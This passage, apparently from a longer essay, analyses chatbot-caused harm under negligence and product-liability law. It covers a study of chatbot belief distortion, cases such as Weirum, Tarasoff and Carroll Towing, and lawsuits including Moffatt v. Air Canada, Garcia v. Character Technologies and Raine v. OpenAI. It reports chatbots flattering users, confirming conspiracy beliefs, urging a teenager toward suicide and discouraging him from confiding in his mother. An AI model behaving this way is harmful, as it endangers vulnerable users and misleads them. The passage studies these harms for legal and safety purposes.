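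The model mostly rated the *potential* for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values. It found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. When users' beliefs were at risk, the chatbot had usually confirmed what they already suspected and had rarely invented something outright. In one pattern, users described everyday events such as technical glitches, and the chatbot treated these events as proof of a conspiracy against them.

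In some conversations, the distortion seemed to have actually happened. Users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people because of beliefs the chatbot had supported. Others had sent messages it had written and immediately regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so a company that waits for complaints will miss these cases.

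The logs can't show that the chatbot caused any of this. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on him might have confronted them without its help. The study found more signs of distortion among users who were vulnerable, attached to the chatbot or dependent on it, but that may be partly because such people were already more likely to make decisions they regretted.

### How rare events add up

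Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with an imaginary chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. They consider this figure cautious, because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the 100 million conversations by the rates they found for Claude gives the following.

| What the model detected | Share of conversations | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
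| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | More than 300,000 |

The figure of 48,000 a day counts conversations with signs of distorted beliefs, not people, and would amount to about 17.5 million conversations a year. If the same people had one every day, only 48,000 people would be affected. If instead 100 million people each had one conversation a day, all with the same small risk, about 16 million of them would have at least one such conversation within a year. The true number is probably somewhere in between, but the researchers looked at single conversations and so can't say where. What a company should do depends on how the risk is spread. If a few people are in serious trouble, someone needs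 to find and help them, whereas a small risk spread over millions calls for a change to the model.

The rates could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level separates "moderate" from "severe". These events are so rare that even a few false alarms matter. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if no conversation were harmful. The researchers could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and they think they probably undercounted it.

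Even if the true rates were a tenth of these, there would be thousands of such conversations every day. That doesn't mean chatbots are worse than the alternatives. Friends also confirm each other's suspicions and write each other's angry messages, but nobody has counted how often they do.

### Which claims are well supported

The best-supported claim is that a few minutes of conversation with a model set up to persuade can change people's political opinions, and that most of the change fades within months. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments on this. There is also good evidence that chatbots can get people to do small, easy things, though it comes mainly from one group of researchers. The finding that approval from a chatbot makes people less willing to make amends rests on three experiments by one team, all in the United States.

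The claim that a chatbot can talk someone into a ruinous or fatal decision rests on individual cases such as Chail's. Krügel and colleagues mention another, that of a man who killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about the future of the planet. These cases show that a chatbot can encourage a terrible act, but not how often the encouragement changes what a person does. Researchers can't ethically test this by randomly assigning people to be encouraged to harm themselves, so the evidence will probably keep coming from chat logs and court files.

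Ana's month falls between the two. It was far longer than any of the experimental conversations, with far higher stakes. The experiments make it quite plausible that the chatbot affected her decision, particularly if she already liked the idea, but they can't show that it did. They are more informative about the company, because anyone who releases a chatbot that remembers its users, approves of their plans and answers their doubts can now read that approval changes people's judgment, that users trust it and return for more, and that telling them it comes from a machine doesn't protect them.

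## What negligence law asks of a company whose product talks

If Ana sued the company that made her chatbot, she would probably claim negligence, which means causing harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would. To win, she would have to prove all five elements of the claim. The company must have owed her a duty of care and breached it by being careless. Its carelessness must have made a difference to what happened (factual cause) and been closely enough connected to her loss (legal cause). She must also have suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate.

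Judges developed these rules largely for accidents with physical things, such as ladders and barges. A product that talks can persuade people, which raises new problems at every stage. The law described here is mainly American, much of it from California. English and Canadian law differ in places.

### Words in a book and words on the radio

Everyone has a duty to use ordinary care not to injure others, so drivers and ladder makers can rarely deny that they owe it. Courts have been much more reluctant to find a duty when the injury results from words.

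Two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The court also refused to make publishers print warnings, because Putnam would have had to investigate the contents to know what to warn about. The First Amendment's protection of free speech influenced the court.

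The family of a nineteen-year-old who killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. They alleged that Osbourne knew many of his fans were troubled and that he sang to them as "you", as if he were talking to each of them. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988), the California Court of Appeal dismissed the case. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs, because they were neither intended nor likely to cause an immediate suicide, and that Osbourne owed no duty of care. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, lists similar failed lawsuits, including one over an eleven-year-old who was partially blinded while copying a stunt from a children's television programme.

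In July 1970 the radio station KHJ, which had almost half of the teenage audience in Los Angeles, sent a disc jockey around in a red car and offered cash to the first listener to find him. Two teenagers who had arrived too late for one prize followed him towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975), the Supreme Court of California upheld a $300,000 verdict against the station and one of the teenagers.

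The station pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. The court replied that accepting this argument would deny compensation to the first victim of any danger, and that the disc jockey had noticed cars following him. The station also feared that shops would become liable for customers who rushed to a sale. The court thought a sale was different because customers hurry for limited stock. The station had stirred up a race with repeated live announcements. Free speech did not protect the station merely because it had done the harm "by word, rather than act".

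The California Court of Appeal explained that Osbourne's case came out differently because he had recorded his songs years earlier. He did no "real time" urging and had no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners.

### Counsellors, therapists and people in danger

KHJ had created a danger, which courts treat differently from failing to protect someone from an existing one. In American law, a stranger who watches a man drown usually has no duty to rescue him, but a hospital must protect its patients because it has a special relationship with them.

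Kenneth Nally, 24, killed himself in 1979 after talking to pastors at his church about his depression. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that the pastors had no such duty, even if they could foresee his suicide. They had no control over his surroundings, and he wasn't their patient. The court worried that a duty would discourage people from offering free help, and that troubled people would stop confiding in anyone if they thought doing so might land them in a psychiatric ward.

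The decision left open what counsellors owe if they present themselves as professionals. Two of the seven judges thought these pastors did owe a duty, because they had claimed they could treat severe depression and Nally had come to rely on them. The duty was only to recognise the limits of their competence and advise him to see a doctor, and both judges agreed that the pastors had not breached it.

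A therapist may even have to protect a stranger. According to the complaint in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976), Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

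The court held that a therapist who decides that a patient is a serious danger to someone else, or should have decided so by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger. Psychiatrists objected that they can't reliably predict violence and that patients need to trust them. The court answered that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill, and that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings. A lower court later refused to extend the duty to warn to cases where a patient threatens only himself or herself, according to *Nally*.

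### Which of these a chatbot resembles

According to *Tarasoff*, legal duties are conclusions about who should pay for certain kinds of harm, not "discoverable facts of nature". Whether a chatbot company owes such a duty therefore depends on whether the reasons behind the older decisions apply to chatbots.

Putnam escaped liability because it only published what somebody else had written. A developer trains the model that composes the answer, so it is more like the people who wrote the mushroom book, whom the mushroom hunters had not sued. The developer can't check every sentence its model will produce, but it can test how often the model identifies a deadly mushroom as safe.

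The reasons that protected Osbourne from liability help a developer even less. A chatbot composes its messages as the user reads them, in response to that particular user. It therefore goes further than KHJ, whose announcer couldn't hear the teenagers in their cars. The California Court of Appeal also weighed how much a duty would restrict art, and said that courts may require less foreseeability where simple means would prevent the harm. A setting that stops a chatbot from praising suicide is a simple means, and it would not restrict literature.

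But KHJ wrote its own announcements and wanted people to hurry, whereas nobody at the chatbot company wanted Ana to buy a share in a restaurant. The driver who died had taken no part in the contest, so he is more like Ana's sister than like Ana.

*Weirum* is still the closest comparison when a chatbot has urged someone to act. When it has only answered a question, *Winter* is closer, although a developer's position is weaker than a publisher's. If the complaint is that the chatbot failed to get help for someone, the company will rely on *Nally*. But much of the reasoning in that case was about protecting unpaid help, and a company that charges a monthly fee for a companion isn't providing that. A companion that discourages a depressed user from talking to his family has also made his position worse, which makes *Weirum* the closer comparison again.

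*Tarasoff* fits least well, because a therapist knows the patient and a company has millions of users. If 50 of a company's 10 million users were planning serious violence, software that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag 45 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. A court might accept that many false alarms if a flag only led a trained employee to read a few messages, but not if it led to a visit from the police. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists whether providers have any duty to identify dangerous users as an open question. It also describes an OpenAI feature that lets adult users name someone the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. This avoids part of the confidentiality problem, because the user has agreed to the alert in advance.

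In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) reports its conclusion that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. That should protect a company when somebody else uses its model in an unusual way, but it is much less help to a company that runs its own chatbot and knows that thousands of people ask it what to do with their money.

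### How much care is enough

A company that owes a duty must take reasonable care, but not every possible precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit made the best-known attempt to define how much care is reasonable.

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose from a pier in New York and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the man in charge had been away for 21 hours. Was the barge's owner careless to leave it unattended?

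Hand answered that this depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

The harbour was crowded and the days were short, so the judge held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He didn't require anyone to be there all the time, since a barge must not become "the bargee's prison". The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

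Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users. Each year, 50 of them suffer grave harm because of it, and a court would value each harm at $5 million. Each user's annual risk is 1 in 200,000, and the total expected loss is $250 million a year. A safeguard would cost $42 million a year, including what users lose because the chatbot becomes less useful.

The $42 million should be compared with the value of the harms the safeguard would prevent, which is less than the full $250 million because no safeguard prevents everything. If it would prevent half of the harms, which is 25 of them, worth $125 million, the company is negligent to leave it out. The company may leave it out if it would prevent only a tenth, which is five harms worth $25 million. The break-even point is 16.8%, where the harms prevented are worth exactly $42 million.

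The company must also consider cheaper alternatives. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent 20 harms and the $42 million one would prevent 25. The more expensive safeguard would cost another $32 million to prevent five more harms, which total $25 million. Under Hand's formula, the company should install the cheaper one and need not spend more.

This calculation differs in two ways for a product that talks. First, a guard on a saw adds expense and may slow the work, but a chatbot's safeguards also affect people who were never in danger. A chatbot that refuses to discuss death will turn away nurses, novelists and the recently bereaved. Second, the developer keeps control over a chatbot after release, so if it left out a safeguard because it didn't know whether the safeguard would work, it may have to explain why it didn't find out.

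### Putting a price on a life

Many people find it repugnant to apply this formula when lives are at stake. Their most practical objection is that the answer depends on the dollar value assigned to each harm, which nobody can defend. If we value each harm at $10 million instead of $5 million, the safeguard that prevents a tenth of them becomes worth $50 million, and the company must install it.

Another objection is about fairness. The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a slight inconvenience to millions of users can outweigh five deaths, even though each user loses only about $4 worth of money and convenience. Some philosophers think we should instead compare the strongest individual complaint on each side, which clearly favors the five people who would die. But that approach would favor them even if the safeguard cost a billion dollars, and we don't run roads or hospitals that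 way.

If the safeguard makes lonely people spend less time with a chatbot, the company loses revenue, but it isn't obvious that this loss should count as part of the burden. In *Weirum*, the court compared the gravity and likelihood of the danger with the usefulness of the contest, much as Hand would have done. But it used no figures, and it thought it obvious that neither entertainment nor profit could justify the risk of a high-speed chase. KHJ could have entertained its listeners with a safer contest.

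One argument for the formula is that refusing to weigh the harm a precaution might do can also kill people. Some users in despair have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning, and a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave them worse off. Hand's method at least requires us to count them. It works better as a list of what to consider than as a calculation, and Hand himself offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief".

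### Would the safeguard have made a difference?

The person suing must usually show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened "but for" the carelessness. This is hard when the harm resulted from a decision. Nobody can examine Ana, as engineers can examine a ladder's broken rung, to find out what she would have done after a more cautious conversation.

The rule can let a careless company with many users avoid liability. Suppose the $42 million safeguard would have prevented 20 of the 50 harms. Those 20 harms amount to $100 million, so the company was careless to leave the safeguard out. But each of the 50 victims can show only a 40% chance that it would have saved them. Unless they have evidence about their own conversations, all 50 will lose, even though 20 of them would have escaped harm. In this example, the law requires any safeguard that would prevent between 16.8%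 and 50% of the harms, but victims without such evidence cannot enforce that requirement.

In some cases, engineers can rerun a saved conversation to see whether a safeguard would have interrupted it, but they still can't show what the user would have done next.

Courts have ways to relax the rule. California courts ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as Ayanian notes. English judges sometimes ask whether it "materially contributed" to the harm, and Whittaker reports that the taskforce added this approach to its final statement. English law also has the *Fairchild* exception, under which it can be enough that the defendant materially increased the risk. Judges created it for workers who had breathed in asbestos at several firms and couldn't prove which firm's dust had made them ill. It would solve the problem of the 50 victims, but courts have kept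 it narrow because otherwise a company would have to pay for many harms it didn't cause.

### When the later act is the danger

Even if the company's carelessness contributed to the harm, the company can argue that the user's own act broke the chain of causation. American courts traditionally accepted this argument in suicide cases, and usually when someone other than the defendant deliberately committed a crime.

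There have long been exceptions. Hospitals can be liable for the suicide of a patient in their care who they knew was at risk. Many courts also make an exception if the defendant's wrong caused an impulse that the victim couldn't control, and the family in *McCollum* tried to rely on this. A third exception covers people who intend to cause suffering. *Nally* describes a widow who alleged that a man had deliberately threatened and accused her husband until he killed himself. The court let her claim go ahead and held that the man could not use the husband's act as a defence.

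None of these fits a chatbot very well, because the user is usually at home, in control of himself, and dealing with a system that probably intends nothing. A broader rule matters more, which is that a person's reaction does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that reaction is what made the conduct careless. A babysitter who leaves a small child with a box of matches can't avoid liability because the child lit them. In *Weirum*, the teenagers' recklessness was the danger KHJ had created, so their own fault did not excuse the station.

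For chatbots, this rule moves most of the argument back to breach. A company should test how its chatbot responds to people in despair mainly because some of them might kill themselves. If a court finds the company careless for this reason, it makes little sense to then call a suicide too remote for the company to answer for. The court looks at what the company should have guarded against, rather than at how free the user's choice was, as Hart and Honoré would.

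The rule also limits liability. If Ana is so excited by the chatbot's praise that she steps in front of a bus on her way to the bank, the company does not have to pay for her broken leg. She would not have been there without the chatbot, but the purpose of testing financial advice is not to prevent traffic accidents.

### Losing only money

Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property. They are much more cautious when someone has lost only money, partly because one mistaken figure can cost thousands of readers their savings. *Winter* cites a case in which investors who relied on an inaccurate financial publication recovered nothing.

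The usual way round this is to show negligent misrepresentation, meaning that someone carelessly gave false information to a person who was entitled to rely on it. A chatbot's answer to Ana is more like personal advice than a newspaper's list of share prices, which helps her. According to Whittaker, a business will generally be liable in English law if it presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. That covers a bank whose chatbot misstates the bank's charges. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case reasoned similarly. It is less clear that the maker of a general chatbot has presented it as speaking for the company about restaurants. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* finds no settled English authority on a chatbot's negligent misstatements and suggests that such claims may be impractical to bring.

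So Ana's legal position differs from her moral one. Her strongest moral complaint is about the month of argument and praise, but praise isn't false information, the arguments may all have been accurate, and she lost only money. She would have a better legal claim if the chatbot had once told her, wrongly, that a partner can never lose more than half her stake. Her sister, who relied on nothing the chatbot told anyone, has an even weaker claim than Ana. Courts would be much more receptive if the same month of encouragement had ended in an injury.

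### Defective products and careless employees

Negligence requires someone to have been careless. In two other areas of law, a company can be liable even if it was not careless itself, which would help people harmed by a system that nobody can fully predict.

Manufacturers bear strict liability for defective products. *Winter* gives three reasons: the business can best bear the cost, the prospect of paying encourages safety, and carelessness inside a factory is hard to prove. All three apply to chatbots, the last perhaps most strongly. Lawyers now often plead product liability alongside negligence, and McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one such lawsuit against OpenAI.

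It is unclear whether a chatbot is a product. *Winter* held that the ideas in a book are not a product but that an aeronautical chart is, because a pilot uses it as a tool, like a compass. The judges thought software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product. A chatbot seems to resemble both the book and the chart, since it produces expression and people use it as a tool. American courts have usually treated software as a service, though at least one judge has allowed a product claim about a chatbot to proceed. English law applies strict liability only to tangible goods, so it covers a talking teddy bear but probably not the same chatbot on a phone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review this. In most of Canada, injured customers have to prove negligence or rely on a contract.

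Even under strict liability, a plaintiff must show that the product was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits when a safer design was feasible. The second test is close to Hand's formula, except that it applies to the design instead of the designer's conduct, so the two sides will call many of the same experts as in a negligence case.

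Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. In *Carroll Towing*, an employee had helped to check a barge's ropes before the barge broke loose, and his employer had to pay for his negligence. If courts treated chatbots like employees, they would ask whether a human adviser would have been careless to give the same advice. If so, the company would have to pay, even if it could not have predicted what the chatbot would say.

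Courts don't hold a company vicariously liable for its chatbot as they would for an employee, because a chatbot is not a person who can commit a wrong. Under the English statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. An employer is still liable if an employee uses AI carelessly, for instance by passing on a chatbot's advice without checking it. Some duties, such as a hospital trust's duty to its patients, stay with an organisation whatever tools it uses.

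| | Negligence | Strict product liability | Liability for employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The company was careless | The product was defective | An employee did wrong while working |
| If the company took every reasonable care | It is not liable | It may still be liable | It is still liable |
| If nobody could have predicted the particular answer | Liable if it should have foreseen that kind of harm | Liable if the product was less safe than it should have been | Would be liable if a careful adviser would not have given it |
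| Main obstacle with a chatbot | Proving carelessness and its effect | A chatbot may not be a product | A chatbot is not an employee |

A bank can therefore improve its legal position by replacing a human adviser with a chatbot. If a human adviser carelessly pressed a customer into a bad investment, the bank would be liable even if it had done nothing wrong itself. With a chatbot, the customer may have to prove that the bank was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. Ayres and Balkin's rule that using a machine should not reduce the care anyone owes is meant to prevent this kind of result. Product liability would cover some of these cases, but it is hard to call a chatbot defective for being pushy if the bank wanted it to be.

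### Liability without blame

California courts consider "moral blame" when they decide whether someone owes a duty, but it is only one of several factors, which also include the cost and availability of insurance. A company can easily be liable without deserving much blame, or the reverse.

Negligence differs from moral blame partly because the standard of care is objective. A learner driver has to drive as well as a competent one, and it's no defence that she was doing her best. A small company whose well-meaning founders had never heard of sycophancy can be negligent for not testing for it, although we might not blame them much. A company whose managers hope that lonely users will become dependent on its product isn't negligent if the product is reasonably safe, though we can still think badly of the managers.

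Liability also depends on luck. Imagine two companies that leave out the same safeguard. A user of one chatbot dies, while a user of the other is about to harm himself but stops when his mother happens to call. The first company owes the dead user's family millions and the second owes nothing, although they were equally careless. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the first is also more to blame. The law treats them differently simply because only the first has a loss to compensate.

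Luck matters less as a company gains users. If a chatbot gravely harms 1 in 200,000 users a year, a careless company with 10,000 users has about a one in twenty chance of causing such a harm that year, so it will probably cause none. With 10 million users, the company should expect about 50 and can hardly attribute them to bad luck.

Finally, a company can insure itself against liability. In the example, a premium of around $25 per user per year would cover all the harms, before the insurer's own costs. Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, and an insurer may require tests that the company would otherwise have skipped. But insurance doesn't transfer the company's blame to the insurer. An insurer will often prefer to settle a claim quietly, and then the family gets the money without anyone having to explain to them what the chatbot did or why.

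## What courts have decided about chatbots so far

Courts have decided little about chatbots, partly because some cases have settled and partly because most of the lawsuits are recent. An American civil case begins with a complaint, which contains only allegations, and the company can then ask the judge to dismiss it. At that stage the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has therefore not found that the company did anything wrong, although headlines often give that impression. Evidence and verdicts come later, if the parties don't settle first.

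The clearest final decision is Canadian and concerns a few hundred dollars.

### An airline blames its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that bereaved travellers could get a reduced fare, and that they could apply for it after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid the full fare both ways and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link in its answer.

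In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

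Air Canada's argument is a clear example of what Bryson describes, a company blaming a machine to avoid responsibility. But the argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers. Rivers therefore did not need to consider whether a chatbot could be responsible for anything, and Air Canada had not explained why it thought one could be.

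Rivers also dealt briefly with whether Moffatt should have checked the answer and whether Moffatt would have acted differently without the false information, two questions that are much harder in other cases. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt claimed that they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted this because it fitted Moffatt's actions, such as asking about the fare beforehand and pursuing the refund for months afterwards.

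Ana could use similar evidence if she had asked the chatbot, just before she signed, what a partner can lose. In other respects her case is weaker than Moffatt's. Air Canada sets its own fares and can easily check what its chatbot tells people about them, whereas an AI company doesn't set the terms of a restaurant partnership. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

### What the judge held in *Garcia*

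Character.AI is an app for talking to invented characters. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her son Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was fourteen, and was soon addicted. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He left his school basketball team and spent more time alone. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, five days after his parents took away his phone, he found it and asked the character what it would think if he came home to it right away. It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

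Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all her claims proceed. Judge Anne Conway had to assume the facts were as Garcia described them.

The defendants argued that they had owed Sewell no duty of care. Garcia argued first that the company had created a special relationship by controlling the app and aiming it at children. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this, and that a hospital's duty to a patient depends on its ability to supervise and restrain him. Garcia's second argument, which succeeded, relied on Florida law, under which a duty arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Conway held that releasing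 the app could have created such a risk, because the complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers.

This distinction separated KHJ's radio contest from the pastors in *Nally*. The ruling also supports Voinea and colleagues' view that foreseeing a kind of harm is enough, since nobody at the company needed to know about Sewell in particular.

Conway then considered whether the app was a product, as strict liability requires. Courts usually decline to treat ideas and words as products, as in *Winter*. But a Florida court had allowed a product claim against the taxi company Lyft over an app that allegedly distracted a driver, because the complaint was about the app, not any ideas in it. Conway followed this approach and held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia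 had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. In Conway's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

Design and expression may be hard to separate. The characters allegedly wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", which is a design choice but also consists of words. Sycophancy raises the same difficulty, because engineers produce it through training but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes. Ana could probably describe the chatbot's memory of her fears as a design feature, but a complaint that it called the restaurant a good investment would be about what it expressed.

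The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida also kept Google in the case. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left to start a company and later bought computing services from Google. Garcia alleged that Google had also contributed technology, and that its own researchers had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. Conway held that if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so carelessness would not be enough. Her ruling shows that when several parties may have contributed to a harm, a court can ask what each supplied and knew without first working out who contributed most.

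Conway allowed the claims about careless design to proceed. She dismissed only one claim on its merits, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which accused the defendants of outrageous conduct towards Garcia. In Florida this claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's conversations took place on screens. The conduct must also be aimed at the person suing or happen in front of her, and Garcia learned about the conversations only after her son's death.

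Those claims never went to trial. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle with several other families. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Conway had discussed Sewell's suicide in connection with duty, but had not ruled on whether it broke the causal link.

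Garcia's lawyers called the decision "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and suggested that early victories like this might offer "false hope". Both could be right, because a ruling that gives families enough bargaining power to settle may be a poor guide to how they would do in front of a jury.

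### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The defendants' broadest argument in *Garcia* was that the First Amendment barred every claim because the characters' messages were speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that a company may defend its users' rights in court, as a beer seller once did for young men whom Oklahoma didn't allow to buy beer. But she said the company first had to show that the messages were speech.

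The defendants compared the chatbot's output to the lines of characters in video games and to posts on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found these comparisons incomplete. She reasoned that the question is how the chatbot resembles the protected medium, and the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that when a platform programs an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out people's choice about what to express. Barrett was less sure that this is true when the owners leave the decision to a language model.

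Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and she could have changed her mind after hearing more evidence. She was more definite about the chatbot itself, writing in a footnote that it is not a person and so has no constitutional rights of its own.

Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says it is surprising and unfortunate that a chatbot's comments and answers might not count as speech.

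The critics have a point that listeners' interests matter. Someone who asks a chatbot about a banned religious movement has an interest in reading the answer, regardless of who or what wrote it, and a government that blocked such answers would be engaging in censorship. A legal test that counted only a human speaker's choices might miss this. But a negligence claim could still succeed even if a chatbot's output were protected as speech. KHJ had to pay damages even though its announcements were certainly speech.

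The defence is also stronger against some claims than others. Making a company check its users' ages doesn't suppress any particular opinion, although it may keep some people from using the chatbot. Making a company pay because its chatbot argued too well for a restaurant would come much closer to penalising an opinion. So if an appeal court decides that chatbot output is speech, claims about missing safeguards may survive, but Ana's complaint about a month of arguments would be less likely to.

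### Raine and the other California cases

Adam Raine was sixteen when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. They blame decisions OpenAI made when it designed and released the model.

Their lawsuit is now one of twelve against OpenAI that the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order concerned only procedure, and it paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

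The cases share a theory, set out in the petition for coordination, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that made users psychologically dependent on it. The petition alleges that ChatGPT remembered intimate details, had a human-like manner, flattered users, kept prompting them to continue, and was available at all hours, so that it could take the place of other people. It also alleges that ChatGPT missed opportunities to interrupt dangerous thinking when users showed ambivalence or insight. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

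This theory avoids the question of whether a chatbot can intend anything. Conrad Roy's family could point to a girlfriend who told him to go back. The families suing OpenAI instead need to show that the company built a product that would predictably respond to despair in this way, not that ChatGPT wanted anyone to die. On this theory, the encouragement is evidence of what was wrong with the design.

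OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT by getting around its protections, and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it.

The 100 warnings could help either side. If Adam ignored every one, OpenAI can argue that another safeguard of the same kind would have made no difference. But if the software responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, the company would struggle to claim that the danger was undetectable, and the family can ask why the conversation continued. A counsellor who repeatedly told a boy to get help, but also advised him not to confide in his mother, couldn't defend herself by pointing to the good advice.

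Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to cause, as Chail's earlier plan was. They are a weaker answer to the charge of carelessness, because such safeguards are meant to protect people who already think about suicide. The misuse argument has a similar weakness if OpenAI could expect teenagers to try to get around its protections.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on the families' day in the San Francisco court, when they were still trying to find out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

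In a separate San Francisco case, a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fed his delusions about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn had not yet decided who was to blame when he ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May. A company that knows about a particular user and a particular victim is in much the same position as the therapist in *Tarasoff*, and having millions of other users doesn't excuse it.

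### One family, two lawsuits

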